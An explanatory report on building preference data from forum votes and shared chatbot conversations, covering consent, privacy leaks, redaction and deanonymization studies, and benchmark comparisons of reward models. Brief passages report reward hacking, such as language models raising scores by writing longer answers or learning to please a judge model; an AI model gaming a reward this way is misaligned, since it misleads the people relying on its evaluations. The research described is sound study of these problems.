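Searching for phrases such as "As an AI language model" or "I am ChatGPT" is easy and finds the most obvious model-written text. Removing the matches from shared conversations can stop a new model from learning the wrong name, but it leaves the commercial model's tone, structure and factual errors in place. Deleting every refusal also removes the justified ones. On forums, the same search will also match posts by people quoting or mocking a chatbot. Dropping the whole pair is usually better than cutting out a sentence, because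 voters judged the complete answer.

For shared conversations, the builder should record which model wrote each reply, with its version and date. Users of the data can then remove one provider's text, or test whether a reward model has merely learned to recognise GPT-4. This information is often incomplete. ShareChat, for example, has model versions for ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, but not for Claude or Perplexity. For forum comments, the builder can store a detector's score and version instead of deleting what it flags, so that others can choose their own threshold, though this leaves the generated text in the data. Model details and detector scores must stay out of the reward model's input, or it could learn to score answers by their source.

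## Consent and privacy of the people whose words are used

The details that help dataset builders trace a comment or a chatbot reply to its source also make it easier to find the person who wrote the comment or prompted the reply. Most of these people have never heard of the dataset. Making words public, letting researchers use them and letting someone train a model on them are separate decisions. A woman who describes her miscarriage on Reddit has chosen to let strangers read about it. She might welcome a study of how people cope but object to a company using her post to make a chatbot sound sympathetic.

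| Person | Visibility | Research use | Model training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit commenter | Chose it, usually under a pseudonym | Nobody asked | Reddit's user agreement lets Reddit allow it |
| Voter | Only the total is public | Nobody asked | Nobody asked |
| Stack Exchange answerer | Chose it, sometimes under a real name | The open licence allows copying | The same licence allows it, though many people agreed before chatbots existed |
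| ShareGPT uploader | Created a public page | Nobody asked | Nobody asked |
| Person mentioned in someone else's chat | Had no say | Had no say | Had no say |

Reddit and Stack Exchange voters risk little privacy, because neither site shows who cast a vote. Stack Exchange answerers have given the broadest permission for reuse, but it mainly concerns copyright. Version 4.0 of their Creative Commons licence (CC BY-SA) doesn't cover privacy rights. Contributors waive their own privacy rights as far as reuse of the text requires, but they can't waive anyone else's.

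Consent is hardest to handle for people who are mentioned in a chat but aren't part of it. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, give an example from WildChat in which a teacher asks for a recommendation letter and includes the student's marks. Only the teacher had agreed to the release of the conversation.

### How the conversation collections obtained consent

WildChat's developers gave visitors free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for consent to collect, use and share their conversations. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to accept an agreement describing these practices before they typed anything. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that they had to consent twice, and that their consent covered public release.

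This is the clearest consent procedure of the four collections, but people who couldn't afford GPT-4 had more reason to accept. Someone who agreed in March may also not have been thinking about it when they pasted in a medical letter in June. Mireshghallah and colleagues point out that the logs can't show whether users thought they were talking to the tool, the company behind it or the researchers.

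LMSYS-Chat-1M relied on the terms of use of its demonstration website, which told visitors that the service collected their dialogue and might distribute it. A notice like this is easier to overlook than a separate agreement. According to *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026), the dataset's licence forbids people who download the data to pass it on, try to identify anyone or infer sensitive personal details. WildChat's users gave clearer consent, but they have less contractual protection because the dataset now has an open licence that mainly requires attribution.

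Yan and colleagues collected ShareChat's public links through the Internet Archive with approval from an ethics board, and describe no attempt to contact the people who had shared them. Contacting them was probably impossible for most of the pages, because nothing on those pages identified the sharer. In their ethics statement, they write that users shared the conversations voluntarily and that the team didn't bypass any login. Both can be true even if someone created a link for only one coworker. The board's approval of the study's plan doesn't establish that the users consented to it.

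Yan and colleagues also see a scientific advantage in not asking users for consent. They argue that people who know researchers are watching tend to make themselves look better, whereas ShareChat's users decided to share their conversations only after having them.

This is a fair point about what people typed, but they also chose which conversations to share, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge, and probably held back whatever embarrassed them. WildChat's users don't seem to have been especially careful about what they typed either, since OpenAI's moderation tool flagged their messages about twice as often as ShareChat's. Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that some people used WildChat to avoid a ban from OpenAI. If people would have written something different had they known about the researchers, that is a reason to ask their permission.

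### Shared chats in search results

In the summer of 2025 it became clear that many people had made ChatGPT conversations public by mistake. The sharing window had a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with a warning about search engines in smaller, lighter text. Fast Company found nearly 4,500 shared conversations through Google, according to The Washington Times (2025). OpenAI at first called the labelling "sufficiently clear", according to a news report quoted in *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results* (2025). It removed the option on 31 July. *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy preferences* (Willison, 2025) quotes a statement by OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, that there had been too many opportunities to share things by accident.

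Days after the first count, 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* reported that a researcher had copied a far larger set, which included discussions of confidential contracts and people's relationships. OpenAI did not dispute the figure.

OpenAI had nearly 50,000 conversations removed from Google's index, but Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) found 110,000 still in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. The archive would probably have honoured a removal request, but OpenAI had not made one, according to Growtika's *ChatGPT Chats Were Indexed Then Removed From Search but Still Remain Online* (2025).

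ShareChat's conversations come from links in the same archive. They include 102,740 from ChatGPT, the latest from August 2025. The dataset therefore probably contains some accidental disclosures, but counting them would require comparing the two collections.

Other companies have had similar problems:

- **Google:** Shared conversations with Bard, Gemini's predecessor, appeared in search results in September 2023.
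- **Meta:** In mid-2025, some users of the Meta AI app seemed not to realise that they were posting conversations to a public feed.
- **xAI:** In August 2025, Forbes counted more than 370,000 Grok conversations in search results. Fortune (2025) found one with instructions for making an illegal drug. Unlike ChatGPT, Grok had not warned users that shared chats could appear in search results.
- **Anthropic:** In July 2026, people found at least 200 Claude conversations through Google, including résumés and health details, as reported in TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details*.

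Anthropic said it had not given search engines a list of links to shared Claude chats, and suggested that users had posted the links publicly (Horne, 2026, *Ever shared a Claude chat?*). *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* (Southern, 2026) explains that there was also a technical mistake. Each page carried an instruction not to list it in search results, but Anthropic's robots.txt file told Google not to open the pages. Google therefore never read the instruction, and could still list any address it had found elsewhere.

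### What people tell chatbots

Mireshghallah and colleagues ran a commercial detector of personal details on a sample of 5,000 English WildChat conversations, and used GPT-4 to label sensitive topics. Two other studies used different ChatGPT logs. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) paid people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete histories. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) looked specifically for health information.

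| Study | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | Any personal detail the detector found | Over 70% of queries |
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | A sensitive topic, such as drug use or sexual preferences | Almost 15% of queries |
| Zaman and Garimella | Personal information in any of 20 categories | 34.5% of 1.24 million messages |
| *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* | Explicit personal health information | 21% of about 179,000 conversations |

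The 70% figure overstates the share of conversations that expose someone, because the detector counted organisations and the names of fictional characters, and sometimes mistook computer code for web addresses. But it also missed disclosures that contain no name or number, such as when someone reveals a habit by asking how much cannabis to put in a drink.

Personal details also turn up in ordinary tasks. The detector found them in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code, probably because people paste in whole documents. Mireshghallah and colleagues checked strings that it had labelled as bank account numbers and found that most were access keys for online services. Anyone who finds a working key in a public dataset may be able to use it.

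Mireshghallah and colleagues found the topic of health in 4.1% of their sample, while the later study found it in 21%. The two studies used different logs and definitions, so a builder should measure their own data instead of using either number.

### How automated redaction works and fails

WildChat and ShareChat both used Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft, to find personal details in conversations. Presidio finds email addresses and card numbers by searching for fixed patterns, and uses a language-processing model to recognise names and places. The people building the dataset then delete each match or replace it with a placeholder. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that Presidio often missed personal details in WildChat, especially badly formatted ones.

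Yan and colleagues checked their redaction with another model, which flagged about 5% of messages as still containing personal details. They read 50 of the flagged entries and found only 3.7% of the flags correct. If that rate held for all 63,504 flagged messages, about 2,350 of them still contained personal details at that stage. They later dropped 8% of all messages because of unsupported languages or remaining privacy concerns. They concluded that the redaction was highly effective, but they describe no similar check of the messages the model didn't flag. The audit therefore gives a good idea of how often the model flagged messages wrongly, but almost no idea of how often it missed personal details.

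Even perfect removal of names would leave a harder problem. Suppose a user gives her name, says she is a vet in a town of 8,000 people, and asks how to tell her business partner that she has multiple sclerosis. Presidio removes the name. The town has four vets, and the illness affects about one person in 500. The expected number of other vets there with the same illness is

$$3 \times \frac{1}{500} = 0.006.$$

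The job, the town and the illness together almost certainly identify one person, though none of them does so alone. A stricter setting would also remove the town's name, but the user may go on to mention its abbey and its Thursday livestock market, which could still reveal the town.

Participants in the study *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) had agreed that the researchers might share their conversations. The researchers kept the conversations private because they could easily redact addresses, but not remarks such as the year someone became an assistant professor.

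Until recently, identifying someone from such remarks could take an investigator hours. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used a language model with web search to do it for $1 to $4 a person. They chose 338 Hacker News users whose profiles linked to LinkedIn, summarised their posts, and removed names and other direct identifiers. The model identified 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest. People who link to their own LinkedIn page are probably easier to find than people who want to stay anonymous, so the success rate for most forum users is likely to be lower than the study's 67%.

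Redacted interviews that Anthropic released in December 2025 offer a more realistic test. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific publications. Lermen and colleagues apparently identified 9 of 33 scientists. Across all 1,250 interviews, which also cover other professions, *AgentDoxx* (2026) reports 43 matches, or 3.4%. Scientists publish descriptions of their work, which may explain why they are easier to find. None of these studies had a list of true identities to check its matches against.

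Someone can also learn a good deal about a user without finding their name. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which people stated their age, gender, religion or similar facts, then asked a model to guess such facts from the remaining messages. It scored 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Place names may partly explain the country score, since the filter targeted statements about the user, not every mention of a city. The model also misclassified half of the women as men, so some users face a false profile.

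Linking a person's conversations increases the risk to their privacy. WildChat includes a *hash* of each user's IP address, a code that is always the same for the same address. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses these codes, with the user's country and state, to link conversations that may come from one person. This is useful for research, but it also lets someone combine a job mentioned in one conversation with an illness mentioned in another. Simple hashes of older-style IP addresses offer little protection because there are only about 4.3 billion addresses, and a computer can hash them all to find a match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this kind of search.

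Forum users are often easy to identify from the data. SHP-2's Stack Exchange examples include usernames and links to profiles, which help meet the licence's attribution requirement. SHP leaves out usernames but keeps Reddit's post and comment IDs, which lead back to the original page. *OP Reddit Post*, a collection of posts about drug use, replaces usernames with codes but also keeps the IDs, so its creators tell researchers in the documentation to treat every record as identifiable.

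### Why deletion doesn't reach the copies

Deleting a Reddit comment removes it from Reddit's public pages, but SHP still contains comments that people have deleted since the dataset's last update in March 2023. Even if Stanford removed a comment from the dataset, it would remain in every copy that other people have already downloaded.

Mireshghallah and colleagues told WildChat's maintainers about the sensitive conversations they had found, and the current public version leaves those conversations out. Anyone who kept a copy of an earlier version that included them still has them.

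Removing a comment's influence from a trained model is difficult because each preference pair slightly changes many of the model's internal numbers, and later pairs change the same numbers again. The dependable solution is to retrain the model without the comment. "Unlearning" methods are meant to approximate this with less computation, but it is hard to prove that they have worked. The privacy risk also depends on the kind of model, because a language model trained with DPO writes text and could repeat part of a comment, whereas an ordinary reward model outputs only a score.

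Migliarini and colleagues avoided some of these problems by releasing post IDs and annotations without the text of the posts. Researchers use the IDs to download the text from X, and they cannot retrieve posts that their authors have deleted. Two teams may therefore end up with different versions of the dataset, which makes results harder to reproduce. This method also needs a working API, so it will be of little use for Reddit once the public API closes.

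### What European guidance requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identifiable person even if it is already public. Usernames and hashed IP addresses usually count as such information. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the methods others are reasonably likely to use to identify them, taking into account what those methods cost. A search for someone's identity that costs $4 makes it harder to argue that their redacted conversations are anonymous.

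Builders who don't have consent usually rely on *legitimate interest*. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, set out how this applies to AI models in an opinion of December 2024. The builder has to:

1. name a lawful and specific purpose;
2. show that the personal data are necessary for it, which is difficult if less intrusive data would do;
3. weigh the purpose against people's rights and what they could reasonably expect.

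Whether a post is public matters in the third step but doesn't decide the outcome. The board suggests measures that can help, such as leaving out sensitive sources, respecting websites' objections to scraping and letting people opt out. In June 2025 the French regulator, CNIL, added that scrapers should define in advance what they need and promptly delete anything irrelevant.

A builder could reasonably justify using comments from askbaking. Comments from askdocs are much harder to justify, because health data need an additional legal basis. One possible basis covers information that people have clearly made public about themselves. It might apply to what a man writes about his own rash, but not to what he writes about his mother's dementia.

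Builders who hold people's data must also tell them so, although a public notice can be enough if contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort. People can object or ask for erasure, with some exceptions for research. Training a model doesn't end these duties automatically. According to the board, a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it is insignificant. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding to the GDPR that developing AI can be a legitimate interest, while keeping the balancing step and a right to object.

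### A checklist for releasing or reusing the data

1. **Record what each group agreed to.** Include people whom users mention. If someone only made a page public, describe it that way and don't call it consent.
2. **Ask separate questions in new collections.** Let users accept research without accepting public release or model training, and remind them when they return.
3. **Collect less.** Leave out medical and legal forums unless the project needs them. Store the time between two comments and the month, instead of exact posting times.
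4. **Break unnecessary links between records.** Use a new random code for each conversation unless the research depends on following users. Where a licence requires attribution, keep names in a separate file and out of the training text.
5. **Test the redaction on messages that passed.** Have people read a random sample of them, and look for combinations of details as well as names. Search for access keys too.
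6. **Release as little text as the purpose allows.** *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) comes with labels and statistics but no raw messages, apart from two edited excerpts. Even numbers can be revealing, though. The team behind *Sensitive-Topic Leakage* withheld its tables of individual requests because a message's length and scores could lead back to the original conversation.
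7. **Control access to sensitive text.** The creators of *OP Reddit Post* review each request and require an institutional affiliation and a specific research purpose.
8. **Make removal possible.** Publish a contact address, number the versions, and notify people who have downloaded the data when a record goes. Keep a list of the models trained on each version.
9. **When reusing a dataset, get the newest version and read its licence.** Sending LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations to a commercial model for labelling, for example, may break the rule against passing them to third parties. Delete working copies when the project ends.

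## How models trained on free signals compare with those trained on paid comparisons

Developers can use votes as the only preference data, to choose answers for a model to imitate, or for pre-training before training on a smaller set of deliberate judgements. The evidence is weakest for using votes alone and strongest for pre-training, although pre-training helps less as the set of deliberate judgements grows.

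### Votes as the only preference data

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a separate copy of Tülu 2, an open chat model with 13 billion parameters, on each of 14 preference datasets. They tested every copy on 11 benchmarks in six categories. The table shows some of the results, with the average taken over all six categories.

| Training data | Who chose the winner | Pairs | Average | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety |
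|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu 2) | | | 56.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 |
| SHP-2 | Forum voters | 500,000 | 56.9 | 40.3 | 62.2 | 90.4 |
| Stack Exchange | Forum voters | 500,000 | 57.8 | 39.6 | 67.4 | 92.6 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers hired by Anthropic | 158,530 | 58.1 | 43.6 | 65.6 | 93.1 |
| HelpSteer | Paid annotators | 9,270 | 58.0 | 46.5 | 60.3 | 92.5 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Visitors to a public website | 34,269 | 51.5 | 37.7 | 56.7 | 58.1 |
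| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 61.0 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 |

The model trained on Stack Exchange came within 0.2 points of the one trained on HelpSteer, but it was trained on 54 times as many pairs. Its one-point gain over the starting model came entirely from truthfulness. Its scores in the other five categories fell by an average of one point, mostly because of coding, which is odd given that the collection includes Stack Overflow.

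The forum data had the advantage of size, at 500,000 pairs, so Ivison and colleagues also cut the larger sets to 60,908 pairs each. At this size, the model trained on Stack Exchange averaged 56.7, slightly below the model before preference training, and its gain in truthfulness disappeared. The model trained on HH-RLHF averaged 57.8, and the one trained on UltraFeedback averaged 61.0.

These runs were repeated with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method in which a reward model scores the language model's own answers. The average scores were 57.3 for Stack Exchange, 57.9 for HH-RLHF and 62.2 for UltraFeedback. With Stack Exchange data, the coding score rose from 42.4 under DPO to 46.4 under PPO, which is above the starting model's score. One possible reason is that DPO makes the model more likely to write like a forum user, while PPO uses the forum data only to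 train the reward model. But the difference between the two methods was even larger with Nectar, a dataset of AI-written answers with AI labels, so forum-style writing can't be the whole explanation.

Some sets of deliberate human judgements led to lower scores than the forum data. AlpacaFarm, a set of 9,686 crowdworker comparisons, averaged 56.2, and two sets from Chatbot Arena, where unpaid volunteers make the comparisons, averaged 54.7 and 51.5. The Arena averages were low because safety scores fell sharply. With safety excluded, the 2023 Arena set averaged 52.2, compared with 50.8 for Stack Exchange and 49.8 for the starting model. A developer who planned to handle safety separately might reasonably prefer the Arena data.

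Tülu 2 is an old model, and later comparisons have mostly left out forum data. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five datasets, none from forums, on newer models. A Llama 3.1 model's score rose from 50.1 to 50.4 with HelpSteer, 51.4 with UltraFeedback and 54.0 with TuluDPO, the best of the five. HelpSteer, which was labelled by humans, again helped less than UltraFeedback, which was labelled by GPT-4.

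*Skywork-Reward-V2* trained a separate reward model on each of several dozen public datasets and averaged each model's scores on seven benchmarks. The model trained on eli5_rlhf, which judging by its name comes from votes in explainlikeimfive, scored 64.7, above those trained on HelpSteer2 (63.6) and a set of 55,000 Arena comparisons (62.5), but below those trained on HelpSteer3 (68.2) and UltraFeedback (68.8). The datasets differ in size, so these scores are little evidence of how useful a single pair is. They do suggest that choosing carefully among paid datasets matters as much as choosing between paid and free ones.

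### Which forum, and how many pairs

For WorldPM, Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums, and separately on pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics site. The figures are percentages of pairs that the resulting reward models ranked correctly.

| Source | PPE-Human (Chatbot Arena users) | PPE-Objective | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
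|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| Mathematics site only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |

The Reddit model agreed with Arena users only 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. That is a poor result for 800,000 pairs, though it isn't a test of SHP, because these pairs used net votes without Stanford's timestamp rule. Training on Stack Exchange gave better results on every benchmark. Training on the mathematics site alone worked about as well as training on the whole network, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that people's preferences carry over from one subject to another. At least some of what the model learns must be general, such as whether an answer is complete and addresses the question.

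They then scaled Stack Exchange up to 15 million pairs and trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. The results depended on the kind of test:

- **Adversarial tests** contain well-written answers with an inserted error, or answers that miss the question. The loss fell steadily for all three model sizes.
- **Objective tests** have answers that researchers can check, in coding, maths, knowledge and instruction following. The smallest model didn't improve on any of the six. The 7-billion-parameter model improved a little on two and got worse on harder ones, while the largest improved on all of them.
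- **Subjective tests** ask the model to predict the choices of Arena users, HelpSteer2's annotators or GPT-4. None of the models improved steadily with more data, and in some cases the loss rose.

The largest model's loss dropped suddenly late in training, after about 12.6 million pairs. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and think the model found a more general way to represent preferences. It happened in one run, so it is hard to know whether it would happen again.

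The most important result for anyone who wants votes to replace paid comparisons is that millions of extra votes didn't improve scores on subjective tests. Those tests measure how well a model predicts which answer people will choose, which is what paid comparisons are for.

### The preference for longer answers

Length explains part of this. Longer answers tend to get more votes on Stack Exchange, and reward models learn this quickly. Very early in training, Wang and colleagues' model ranked 82% of validation pairs correctly when voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. The first figure then stayed about the same, while the second rose slowly as the model trained on millions of pairs.

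An overall accuracy figure would hide this. If the longer answer wins in 60% of pairs, the early model scores

$$0.6 \times 82\% + 0.4 \times 57\% = 72\%,$$

which looks respectable for a model that is leaning heavily on length. The model's predictions also correlated with length more strongly than the votes did, so it was exaggerating a tendency in the data as well as copying it. The exaggeration shrank with more data and larger models.

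A reward model's bias toward long answers becomes a bigger problem when a language model is trained against it, because the language model can raise its score just by writing more. Singhal and colleagues studied this in *A Long Way to Go* (2023), using three sources of preference data, including Stack Exchange. When they rewarded length alone instead of using the reward model, they reproduced most of the improvement that reinforcement learning had made over the starting models. Some of that apparent improvement may have come from evaluators who also preferred long answers.

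To separate style from content in their tests, Wang and colleagues adjusted the score gap between two answers:

$$R = \alpha D + \beta \cdot Z.$$

$D$ is the difference in reward, and $Z$ contains the relative differences in length and in the number of lists, headings and bold passages. The relative difference in length is the difference divided by the sum, so answers of 300 and 200 words give 100/500 = 0.2 before normalisation. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are those that best fit the judges' choices. A reward model that ignores length then no longer loses points just because the judges like long answers.

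With this adjustment, the largest model predicted Arena users' choices better than the 7-billion-parameter one, but training on more pairs still didn't produce a clear gain. So length can't be the only difference between what voters and judges prefer. Wang and colleagues suspect other differences in taste, and point out that the judges make mistakes. In one of their examples, an Arena user preferred a false proof about divisibility to a correct counterexample, while WorldPM scored the counterexample higher. They also argue that models will understand human preferences only when people stop consciously labelling them. A few chosen examples can't support so broad a claim, and developers still need to know when their users like an answer for reasons that voters don't share.

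The judge's instructions also affect the results. Wang and colleagues had a small chat model write 256 answers to each prompt and used WorldPM to pick the best. On AlpacaEval, where the judge chooses the better output, the 72-billion-parameter version of WorldPM did best after only 600,000 training pairs. On Arena Hard, where the instructions call for concise answers, it kept improving until about 10 million pairs.

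### Why human-written pairs may transfer poorly

Two forum answers often differ in obvious ways. One person explains the problem properly, while another writes two careless lines or tells the asker to search the site. Two answers from the same modern chatbot are usually both polite, complete and well formatted, and may differ only in a wrong date or a missed instruction. A reward model that has learned to recognise carelessness therefore has little basis for choosing between them. Meta bought new comparisons for Llama 2 every week for a similar reason.

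Askell and colleagues tested a partial remedy in which they kept the winning comments from their Reddit pairs but replaced the losing ones with text from a language model of about 3 billion parameters. Pre-training on these pairs transferred much better to HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a description, and somewhat better to comparing summaries, but the results on ethics questions were mixed. All of HellaSwag's wrong answers and many of the summaries are machine-written, whereas the ethics questions contain no machine-written text. This pattern fits the idea that a reward model should be trained on the kind of text it will score.

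In the mixed pairs, a person wrote every winning answer and a model wrote every losing one. A reward model could therefore do well on them by learning to spot machine-written text, which wouldn't help it choose between two chatbot answers.

A model may also learn less from forum text than its accuracy suggests. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) includes votes on Stack Exchange's mathematics site among its tasks and raises the problem of familiarity. Popular items have more copies on the web, so a language model has probably seen them more often during its original training. It might then predict popularity by recognising the item instead of judging the text, which it can't do with a new chatbot answer. Testing on forum answers posted after the model's training data ends would reduce this problem, but the results would also reflect any change in topics or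 taste since then.

### Votes as a filter

Builders can also use votes to select answers for a model to imitate, which requires no losing response. Votes can be less accurate for this than for ranking two decent answers, because highly voted answers only need to be good most of the time. That condition is plausible, since Stoddard found that few mediocre links become very popular.

In 2023, researchers at Meta and several universities trained *LIMA*, a chat model, on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, 400 of them from Stack Exchange. In a separate experiment, they trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, each on 2,000 examples from a different source, and had ChatGPT grade the models' answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. The model trained on filtered Stack Exchange answers averaged 3.83, compared with 3.33 for the one trained on unfiltered answers and 3.49 for the one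 trained on wikiHow articles, which are well written but all answer "how to" questions.

Half a point is a large improvement for a filter that costs almost nothing, but votes were only part of the filter. For the main LIMA dataset, the team took the top answer to each question if it scored at least 10, and removed answers that were very short or long, used the first person or referred to other answers. These rules make answers read more like a chatbot's, which ChatGPT may have favored as the judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the votes. Adding more filtered examples, up to 32,000, made little difference.

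A developer can also filter the votes by removing pairs in which a reward model disagrees with the voters, although this made little difference for Stack Exchange. Wang and colleagues also trained on the pairs that such a filter would remove, keeping the voters' labels. The model trained on the pairs with the strongest disagreement ranked only 15.8% of RewardBench's pairs and 35.0% of PPE-Objective's correctly. Reversing all its choices would give 84.2% and 65.0%, about the same as the scores of a model trained on the pairs where the reward model most strongly agreed with the voters.

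This could mean that the voters were wrong in the disputed pairs, but it would also happen if the votes were random. Keeping only the random votes that matched the reward model would reproduce its judgements, and keeping only the others would reverse them. Filtering in either direction therefore adds a good deal of the reward model's bias to the labels. Wang and colleagues decided against filtering for this reason, and treated the contradictions as real differences in what people prefer.

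### Votes before deliberate judgements

Votes don't need to be as reliable for preference pre-training as they do when used alone, because later training on deliberate judgements can correct the preferences a model learned from them. Askell and colleagues tested preference pre-training on models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. They pre-trained each model on Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia data, then trained it on small sets of pairs about summaries, HellaSwag's continuations or ethics, and compared it with a model that had no preference pre-training.

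With 500 pairs, pre-training clearly helped models larger than about 1 billion parameters but not smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped the larger models, but less. This is good evidence that forum data can reduce the number of deliberate judgements a developer needs. However, none of the tasks involved choosing between two chatbot answers, and each test set came from the same source as the final training data, so the experiments didn't show whether pre-training would also help in a new setting.

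Wang and colleagues later tested this more broadly by training reward models on three deliberately collected preference datasets, starting either from an ordinary Qwen2.5 model or from one that had already been trained on the 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. The table shows results for the 72-billion-parameter models, with the adjustment for style. The last two columns are averages of eight objective tests.

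| Deliberate data | PPE-Human without pre-training | PPE-Human with | Objective tests without | Objective tests with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | 64.8 | 66.7 | 69.7 | 74.9 |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 | 65.1 | 66.9 | 72.2 | 75.5 |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 | 68.1 | 68.9 | 78.1 | 79.0 |

On the objective tests, the benefit of pre-training falls from 5.2 points to 3.3 and then 0.8 as the deliberate data grow. It falls less for the 7-billion-parameter models, from 2.6 points to 2.1 and then 1.6. Size may not be the only reason, because the datasets also come from different sources. Paid annotators labeled HelpSteer2 and GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback, while RLHFlow combines many sources and may cover more of what the tests measure.

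Pre-training also helped to predict Arena users' choices, even though adding more votes alone had not. The model may have learned from the votes to recognize useful features of an answer, and then learned from the deliberate pairs how much weight people give them. This would explain why as few as 7,000 pairs could make a difference.

Pre-training on votes also made the models less easily misled by style. On a set of RewardBench pairs with deliberately misleading answers, the large HelpSteer2 model scored 69.4% without pre-training and 80.3% with it. After the adjustment for style, the scores were 84.9% and 87.3%, so most of the improvement probably came from relying less on length and formatting. The 15 million vote pairs include far more cases of a short answer beating a long one than a paid set of 7,000 can.

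Safety was an exception, with no consistent improvement for the largest models. WorldPM became more likely to treat harmless requests as dangerous if they sounded dangerous, such as questions about weapons in video games. Developers who use forum pre-training should still collect separate safety comparisons.

Better reward models don't always produce better language models. Ivison and colleagues added Stack Exchange and other datasets to UltraFeedback when training a 13-billion-parameter reward model, which raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8. But the language model they trained with it averaged 61.6, slightly below the 62.2 they got with UltraFeedback alone. They combined the datasets, though, instead of training on the forum data first.

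Wang and colleagues got a better result when they used a reward model pre-trained on forum data to train a 32-billion-parameter chat model with reinforcement learning. The chat model scored 64.5 on Alibaba's internal coding test, compared with 56.6 for one trained the same way but without the forum pre-training. It also scored higher on instruction following (66.2 against 61.2) and creative writing (78.1 against 73.5), and about the same on AlpacaEval. These are substantial gains on realistic tasks, but Alibaba used its own undisclosed preference data, and outsiders can't rerun the internal tests.

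### A budget example and AI-generated labels

Suppose a small company wants to train a 72-billion-parameter reward model and can afford 7,000 paid comparisons. At the $1.30 each that Banerjee and colleagues assumed, they would cost $9,100. If they are about as useful as HelpSteer2's, the company can expect the model to average 69.7% on the objective tests. If the company first pre-trains the model on forum data, it can expect an average of 74.9% with the same comparisons.

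The pre-training data are free, but training on them isn't. The 15 million pairs contain about 30 billion tokens, and a common rule of thumb puts the computation at six operations per parameter per token:

$$6 \times (72 \times 10^9) \times (30 \times 10^9) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{22}.$$

A processor that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second would need about 9,000 hours. At $2.50 an hour, that would cost $22,500, more than twice the cost of the comparisons. Using 5 million pairs would cut this to $7,500, and Wang and colleagues found substantial gains with that many. The company could avoid almost all of the cost by starting from the pre-trained model that Alibaba has released.

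AI-generated labels are the other cheap option. Banerjee and colleagues estimated that they cost about one cent a pair, so 100,000 pairs would cost about $1,000.

| Plan | Cost of labels | PPE-Human | Objective tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 paid pairs | $9,100 | 64.8 | 69.7 |
| 7,000 paid pairs after forum pre-training | $9,100 | 66.7 | 74.9 |
| 100,000 AI-labelled pairs | $1,000 | 65.1 | 72.2 |
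| 100,000 AI-labelled pairs after forum pre-training | $1,000 | 66.9 | 75.5 |

The table uses the scores for HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback, on the assumption that the company's own data would be of similar quality. On these figures, AI labels are cheaper and slightly better than the small paid set, and pre-training on forum data improves the results of both. The two pre-trained models score too similarly to choose between them on scores alone.

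Human judgements can also make AI labels better. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, a small model learned from 30% of a dataset's human labels and then labelled the rest. The researchers gave each new label a weight of

$$2\big(\sigma(g) - 0.5\big),$$

where $g$ is the gap between the small model's scores for the two responses. A gap of 1 gives a weight of 0.46, and a gap of 0 removes the pair's influence entirely. A larger model trained this way did better than one trained on human labels, and on HH-RLHF the method still worked with only 20% of the human labels, or about 34,000 pairs. At $1.30 each those would cost $44,000, compared with $221,000 for the full set. The researchers mostly ran each experiment once and used another reward model as the judge, so the method may partly have taught the larger model to please that judge.

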